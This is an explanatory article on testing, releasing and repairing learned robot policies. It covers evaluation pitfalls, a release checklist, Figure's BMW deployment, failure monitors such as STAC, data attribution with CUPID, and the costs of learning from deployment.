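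Staff also make a robot's test results look better without meaning to. They step out of its way, turn on the light and leave objects within reach. After months with it, they also know that "put the cup in the sink" works and "clear up that mug" doesn't. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, rewording the instructions lowered π0's success rate from 94.2% to 61.0%, and tests using only the developers' usual wording would have missed this drop.

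Demonstration videos are even weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to show. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) warns that viewers may be seeing the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid what the robot can't do, with cuts that hide delays. A robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A long uncut video is better evidence that the robot can do the task, but it doesn't show how many earlier attempts failed.

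Repeated testing in the same homes can also make a policy look better than it is. Suppose a team has ten versions of a policy that all truly succeed 80% of the time, and gives each 50 trials. The best version will typically score around 88% by luck. Developers also fix the failures they see in those homes, as they should, but the homes have then shaped the policy. The team needs some homes that it does not test in until it has chosen the final version.

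Finally, a test covers the robot and its surroundings at only one time. A company that tests only in June has not tested the robot on dark winter afternoons or in a living room with a Christmas tree. Gripper pads later wear, cameras move, and families buy new bowls. A software update may also change the policy, and the old results then apply to a version that customers no longer have.

### A checklist for release

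1. Write down the thresholds before the first trial. They should cover the success rate, the worst acceptable result in a single home, and the failures that would stop the release outright, such as dropping glass near a person. Decide in advance what counts as success, how long the robot may take and when a person may step in.
2. Reserve homes that supplied no training data and that developers have not used for tuning. Choose them to match the site survey, including awkward homes, and test only the final version there.
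3. Visit many homes for a few trials each, and report every attempt.
4. Change each important factor by itself, in small and large steps, then test pairs of changes. Include at least one instruction that should make the robot do something different in the same scene.
5. Use several robots, with at least one worn unit and one that an ordinary technician has set up.
6. Recruit people who have never used the robot. Tell them what it can do, let them choose their own words, and keep the developers out of the room.
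7. Record where each failed attempt went wrong, and watch the successful ones too. In one RoboLab trial that counted as a success, the robot also put an orange in the bin that nobody had asked it to move.
8. Repeat the relevant tests after any change to the policy, the cameras or the gripper.

The threshold for success should apply to the lower end of the margin of error, not to the score itself. Suppose a company requires at least 90%, and its robot succeeds in 94% of 500 trials. With five trials in each of 100 homes and a within-home correlation of 0.2, the lower end of the 95% range is about 91%, so the robot passes. With 20 trials in each of 25 homes and the same correlation, the lower end is about 89%, so the company would have to test in more homes before release, even though the robot's score is the same.

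## Finding and repairing failures after deployment

A robot released with a 90% success rate fails one task in ten, and some of those failures will come from conditions nobody tested. The company has to notice them at sites it doesn't control, find their causes, and change the policy without making it worse elsewhere.

### A humanoid on a car production line

Figure's work at BMW's Spartanburg plant is a useful case because the supplier, the customer and an outside reporter have all described it. In each cycle, the robot loaded three sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. Its targets, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift and to run without anyone having to pause or reset it.

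Assembly Magazine points out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) describes the work as reliable and precise but gives no success rate either. The published totals allow only a rough estimate. The robot moved about 90,000 parts, or about 30,000 cycles, in 1,250 hours. At a success rate of exactly 99%, 300 of those cycles would have failed, or two to three per ten-hour shift. Unless the robot corrected those failures itself, a person would have had to step in, so a shift without interventions required a success rate well above 99%.

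The project looked smaller in outside reporting than in Figure's early statements. In February 2025, Adcock wrote that a "fleet" of robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson said that a single robot was practising one task outside production hours (Del Rey, 2025, *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI exaggerating …?*). The robot moved to live production around March. The 1,250 hours amount to 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays, so full production work filled only part of the ten months.

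Figure has publicly described only hardware failures. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot. The company calls hardware failures "minimal" but gives no count, and it does not say how often the policy misplaced a part. Its account therefore does not show whether narrow training caused any failures at the plant.

The project does provide some evidence that training robots for one controlled site can work. BMW Group found that movements trained in the laboratory transferred to shift work faster than expected. The company had deliberately chosen a highly automated part of the plant, where automated vehicles already delivered most of the material.

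Figure's newer robot has a less predictable job there, sorting loose parts from large containers into a trolley. The containers may shift in transit, so the robot has to adjust to their position. BMW is still validating this use, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, which gives no failure rates.

### Selling a home robot with remote help

1X is selling its NEO robot before the robot can do every chore alone. Market Business News reports that customers can subscribe for $499 a month instead of buying it, and that 1X planned to start US deliveries in 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. These plans don't show how well the robot works in customers' homes.

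Scheduled remote supervision suits chores that the owner already knows the robot can't do. It doesn't help with unexpected failures, such as a dropped plate, unless an operator is available at that moment. Buyers also need to know what share of chores an operator handles. If a robot completes 95% of its chores but needs a person's help with half of them, the operator is doing some of the work that the owner is spared.

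### How failures come to light

Many companies will first hear of a failure from a customer. Customers notice a broken glass but may not report a badly folded towel, and some will stop asking the robot to fold towels. Their reports also rarely include what an engineer needs, such as the camera's position or the exact wording of the instruction.

Software can monitor a robot for signs of failure while it works. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Christopher Agia's 2026 doctoral thesis at Stanford, tested several kinds of monitor. One kind compares what the robot sees with images from earlier successful runs and raises an alarm when they differ too much. In a simulated task, two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and they succeeded 41% of the time. Three monitors of this kind raised an alarm in every trial, including the successful ones. An unfamiliar scene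 warrants caution, but a policy that generalises well will often succeed in one.

Agia therefore developed a monitor called STAC, which checks whether the robot keeps changing its plan. Suppose a policy predicts 16 movements, carries out 8 and then predicts 16 more. The last 8 movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. When the robot is working normally, the two plans should roughly agree. A policy that can pass a vase on either side may produce different plans by chance, so STAC samples many plans each time and compares their distributions. It adds up the differences during the task:

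$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of movements the robot carries out between predictions, and $j$ is the number of comparisons so far. $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new distributions for the overlapping movements, and $\hat D$ measures how far apart they are. STAC raises an alarm when $\eta_t$ passes a threshold.

Agia set STAC's alarm threshold for simulated tasks by running 50 successful trials and choosing the level that 95% of them stayed below. This required no examples of failure. In the box-closing task, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful trials.

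A robot can also carry out the wrong plan without hesitation, such as putting a cup in the wrong cupboard. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC detected only 44% of them. Agia added a general-purpose vision-language model that used video to assess whether the robot was making progress. Together, the monitors detected 93% of these failures, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. The model needed video because it classified every successful box-closing trial as a failure when given only a single image. GPT-4o took about 14 seconds to answer, which is fast enough to report a stalled robot but too slow to stop a glass from tipping over.

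On a physical robot that pushed a chair, the combined system detected all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. It took 9.6 seconds on average to detect a failure. Because it detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them, it can prevent further damage but not necessarily the first mistake.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Let $p$ be the robot's failure rate, $d$ the share of failures the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of successful attempts that set it off. The probability that an alarm is real is

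$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose the monitor performs as it did in the chair test, with $d=1$ and $f=0.1$. If the robot fails 5% of the time, about one alarm in three is real. If a better policy cuts failures to 1%, only about one alarm in eleven is real.

When a failure detector raises many false alarms, remote operators spend much of their time checking robots that are working properly. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each do ten tasks a day, a 5% failure rate would mean 500 failures a day. A detector that caught all of them but also flagged 10% of the successful tasks would add 950 false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, checking all 1,450 would take about 121 hours a day, or 15 people's full shifts.

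One false alarm in 10 successes is also weak evidence about $f$, because the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. STAC's theoretical limit on false alarms holds only under conditions like those of the calibration trials, which a new customer's home may not match. A company should therefore measure false alarms at real sites before deciding how many operators to hire. It can also set a different threshold for each task, accepting more false alarms when the robot carries glass than when it folds towels.

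### Reproducing a failure

To repair a failure, engineers first have to reproduce it. They need the camera images, joint readings, commands and instruction from the minute or so before the failure, along with the software version. If the robot saves only a message such as "task failed", they have to guess what went wrong.

Engineers should rule out hardware faults before changing the policy. If the same policy works on a second robot in the same spot, the cause is probably a fault in the first robot, such as a worn gripper, a moved camera or a bad cable. Retraining the policy to compensate for one faulty robot could make it worse on all the others.

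If the second robot fails too, the team can recreate the scene and change one factor at a time until the failure disappears. A failure that happens in only 5% of attempts may take about 60 attempts to reproduce, or three hours at three minutes each. After the repair, the team needs about 60 more attempts without a failure before it can reasonably believe that the repair worked.

### Tracing a failure to the training data

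Once the team can reproduce the failure, it has to decide whether the robot learned the wrong behaviour from the recordings or the recordings lacked the right one. *CUPID* (Agia and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding harmful recordings by estimating how the robot's success rate would change if a given demonstration counted slightly more in training. Retraining the policy once for every demonstration would measure this directly but take far too much computation, so CUPID uses the gradients already used in training.

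For each action $a'$ that the robot took in situation $s'$, the method estimates the influence of a recorded action $a$ in situation $s$:

$$\psi=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}H_{\mathrm{bc}}^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a)$$

The last part, $\nabla_\theta\ell(s,a)$, is the gradient of the training error on the recorded frame. $H_{\mathrm{bc}}$ describes how the training error curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse turns that gradient into an estimated change in the parameters. The product is positive if giving the frame more weight would make the robot's action more likely. CUPID then adds up these influences over whole trials:

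$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\Big]$$

where $\xi$ is the demonstration, $\tau$ is a trial of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A demonstration scores badly if it encouraged the actions that the robot took in failed trials. The team can delete the worst demonstrations and retrain.

Agia's thesis describes a test in which the training data contained a shortcut. A robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, a white background usually went with horizontal pulls. In trials with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the top book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). After CUPID removed some demonstrations, the retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%).

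In another test, the robot had to put a recycling bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot failed every trial. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, even with no successful trials for comparison. Policies trained on the data it chose succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. A policy trained on data chosen by a filter that scored the quality of demonstrations, without using the robot's results, still slid the bin.

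Both datasets already contained the behaviour the robot needed. CUPID can change the balance between recorded behaviours by deleting demonstrations, but it can't teach a robot to open a round door knob if nobody recorded one. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

The calculation takes about as much computing as training the policy, and the physical tests used only 120 to 160 demonstrations per task. Examining a large dataset would therefore take a lot of computing. Agia's team partly got around this by choosing data with a small policy, which also improved π0 when they fine-tuned it on the same task. A company may therefore be able to use a small model to find problems in its data and use the results to improve a large one.

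### Learning from corrections and the robot's own attempts

When the data lacks the right behaviour, someone has to record it. An operator can watch the robot work and take over when it goes wrong. This is a practical version of DAgger, and it collects corrections in the situations where the policy fails. But taking over interrupts the task, operators correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to make a slow robot faster. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) therefore combined corrections with the robot's own attempts, both good and bad.

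Their method, called RECAP, first trains a second network to predict how many steps remain before the task is complete. People label each attempt as a success or failure. Every step costs 1 point, and a failure adds a large penalty, so the predicted value $V$ is roughly minus the number of steps left. The network can then judge a stretch of $N$ steps by its advantage:

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t)$$

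where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at each step and $o_t$ is what the robot observes. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps while the robot is folding a shirt. If it predicts 40 after another 50 steps, the advantage is $-50-40+100=10$, so the robot did better than expected. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −70.

The policy trains on all of this data, with each action labelled by whether its advantage was above a set threshold. Human corrections always get the positive label. In use, the robot always receives the positive label, which steers it toward the better actions. The quality labels in π0.7 work similarly, but people assigned them, while the second network assigns most of the labels here.

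After learning from attempts and corrections, the robot successfully completed more than twice as many tasks per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it failed about half as often. Amin and colleagues also ran it for 13 hours making espresso and for over two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. These runs show that the robot can work for hours, though the company chose which runs to present.

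One experiment resembled fixing a fault after a user complains. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so the team counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up on top. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that the method can remove a specific mistake, but the test used a single orange shirt that always started flat in the same position, so it doesn't show whether the repair carries over to other shirts.

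Assembling cardboard boxes took more work. In each of two rounds, robots made 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert could step in. Output per hour fell after the first round but reached twice its starting level after the second. A company that judged the repair after one round might have abandoned it. In all these experiments, people still labelled results and reset the scene between attempts.

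### Repairing one task without damaging others

Practice on one task can undo skills a robot already had. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* measured this in simulated homes, where a robot controlled by π0.5 picked up objects such as boxes, spatulas and cups. Before practice, it succeeded in about 30% of attempts. The researchers then had it practise between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing one object with one scene, for 10 rounds of 20 attempts per task.

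They compared three ways to learn from these attempts. The simplest fine-tuned the policy to imitate its own successes. The second left the policy unchanged, sampled 32 possible actions at a time, and used another network, called a critic, to choose the best. The third, OGPO, trained the policy to produce actions that the critic rated highly.

When the robot practised one task, it improved at that task but got worse at picking up objects it had not practised. Practising many tasks with either of the two methods that used a critic also improved its performance on tasks outside the training set, by up to 58 percentage points over the original policy in new scenes and 39 points with new objects. Imitating successes helped much less. A team repairing a fault should therefore train the robot on a wide range of tasks together, not only the one that customers complained about.

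Practice can raise a policy's average success rate while making it worse at some tasks. After practice on 144 tasks, OGPO did well on most new objects but succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, far below the original policy. Using the critic only to choose actions gave a 44% success rate with the bottles. In LIBERO, where the tasks differ more from one another, the researchers saw skills getting worse but no comparable gains on unseen tasks. All these tests ran in simulation, so a company can't assume the same gains on its own robots.

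To keep damage from building up over successive training runs, Amin and colleagues also started each round from the pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far, instead of continuing from the last version. This takes more computing.

### Retesting and releasing in stages

Because a repair can damage any skill, the team has to retest the old tasks before every release. Suppose the robot has 20 tasks and the team runs 50 trials of each, at three minutes per trial. That takes

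$$20\times 50\times 3=3{,}000\ \text{minutes}=50\ \text{robot-hours}$$

before anyone visits a customer. If a person needs another minute to reset the scene after each trial, it takes about 67 hours. With weekly releases, the trials alone would take 2,600 robot-hours a year.

This test would still often miss moderate damage, such as a drop in a task's success rate from 90% to 80%. Detecting that reliably takes about 200 trials per task, or 200 robot-hours for all 20 tasks. Testing 20 tasks also creates a roughly 40% chance that at least one undamaged task will look significantly worse through bad luck. The team can repeat the trials for any task that looks worse before holding back the release.

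The company can also run the new policy in the background on customers' robots while the old one stays in control. This shows where the two would act differently, but not whether the new actions would have worked.

The company should then release the update to a few customers before the rest. Twenty robots doing ten tasks a day make 1,400 attempts in a week, but often none of the 20 homes will have an unusual feature such as a glass table. A second group of a few hundred homes is much more likely to include some that do. Releasing in stages limits how many customers a bad update affects, provided the company keeps the old version ready to restore.

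BMW introduces whole robots in a similar way. The company says it first has a robot evaluated at its manufacturer's laboratory on tasks from BMW's production, then runs a short test in the plant, followed by a pilot. BMW first tested AEON, a wheeled humanoid, at its Leipzig plant in December 2025, scheduled another test from April 2026, and planned the pilot for that summer.

### What a late repair costs

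A repair may take little computing time. BMW's robotics centre recorded about 2,000 demonstrations of picking parts from a bin and trained a model on them overnight, according to BMWBLOG. Most of the delay comes from collecting the data and checking the result.

Collecting the 1,200 attempts in the collar experiment would have taken 67 robot-hours if each had used the full 200 seconds allowed. Two rounds of box assembly, at up to ten minutes per attempt, would have taken up to 320 robot-hours. A company that records a condition missing from its training data before release also has to pay for the recording, but it can include the new data in the training and testing it is already doing. If it finds the gap after release, it has to repeat a full round of both.

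Failures also affect the customer. A home robot that stops working leaves chores undone, and a stopped factory robot can delay everyone who needs the parts it handles. If Figure's robot put a part in the wrong slot of the trolley, a worker further along could receive the wrong part for the next car. A dropped glass costs little to replace, but a flooded kitchen or an injury could cost more than the robot.

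Privacy concerns can also slow the repair. The most useful recording of a failure may show a child, a medicine label or a document on the table. If the customer refuses to share it, engineers have to rebuild the scene from a description. The company should agree with customers in advance on which failure recordings it may keep, and for how long.

Lost trust also skews the data. A customer who has seen the robot break two glasses will stop asking it to handle glass. The company then receives fewer reports of broken glasses, so the problem may appear to have gone away. The company will train its next policy mostly on the chores that customers still trust the robot with, so data from deployment can become narrow too.

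### The case for learning from deployment

Many people in robotics argue that companies should deploy early anyway because robots on the job supply the best data. The recordings come from real homes and factories, include the policy's own mistakes, and accumulate while customers pay for the service. Better robots can then bring in more data, which speeds up further improvement. Understanding AI calls this cycle a flywheel. A correction made on one robot can also improve the whole fleet. BMWBLOG reports that Arnaud Robert, who runs AEON's maker Hexagon Robotics, told an audience at BMW that data from people steering the robots improves the model for all of them at once.

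The argument is strongest for large fleets with shared problems. If a repair like the collar one takes 67 hours of attempts and 50 hours of retesting, at $100 an hour for the robot and its attendant, it costs $11,700. That is about $12 per robot in a fleet of 1,000, but $1,170 per robot in a fleet of ten. If only the 20 customers with glass tables benefit, the repair costs $585 per customer.

A large fleet also collects attempts quickly. The simulated robot needed 28,800 attempts to practise 144 tasks for ten rounds, and 1,000 robots doing ten tasks a day would make that many in three days. The simulator scored every attempt automatically, but in a home someone has to judge whether the towel is folded properly. A model that watches video could judge some of the attempts, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

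Learning from deployment also requires a robot that already succeeds fairly often. Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots need data to become useful but must do useful work to collect good data. Trial-and-error learning has the same weakness, because there is nothing to reward if the robot never succeeds. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot learning to hammer a nail took 50 hours with carefully designed rewards, and about six hours with 25 human demonstrations instead.

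The best places to learn from deployment are sites where mistakes do little damage and can be reversed, many robots do similar work, and trained staff are nearby. Sorting parts in a warehouse can meet these conditions. A home with small children and expensive glassware usually doesn't, especially if the company has sold only a few robots. A narrowly trained robot in that home would mostly produce recordings of its failures, and the family might return it before the company had enough recordings to fix them.
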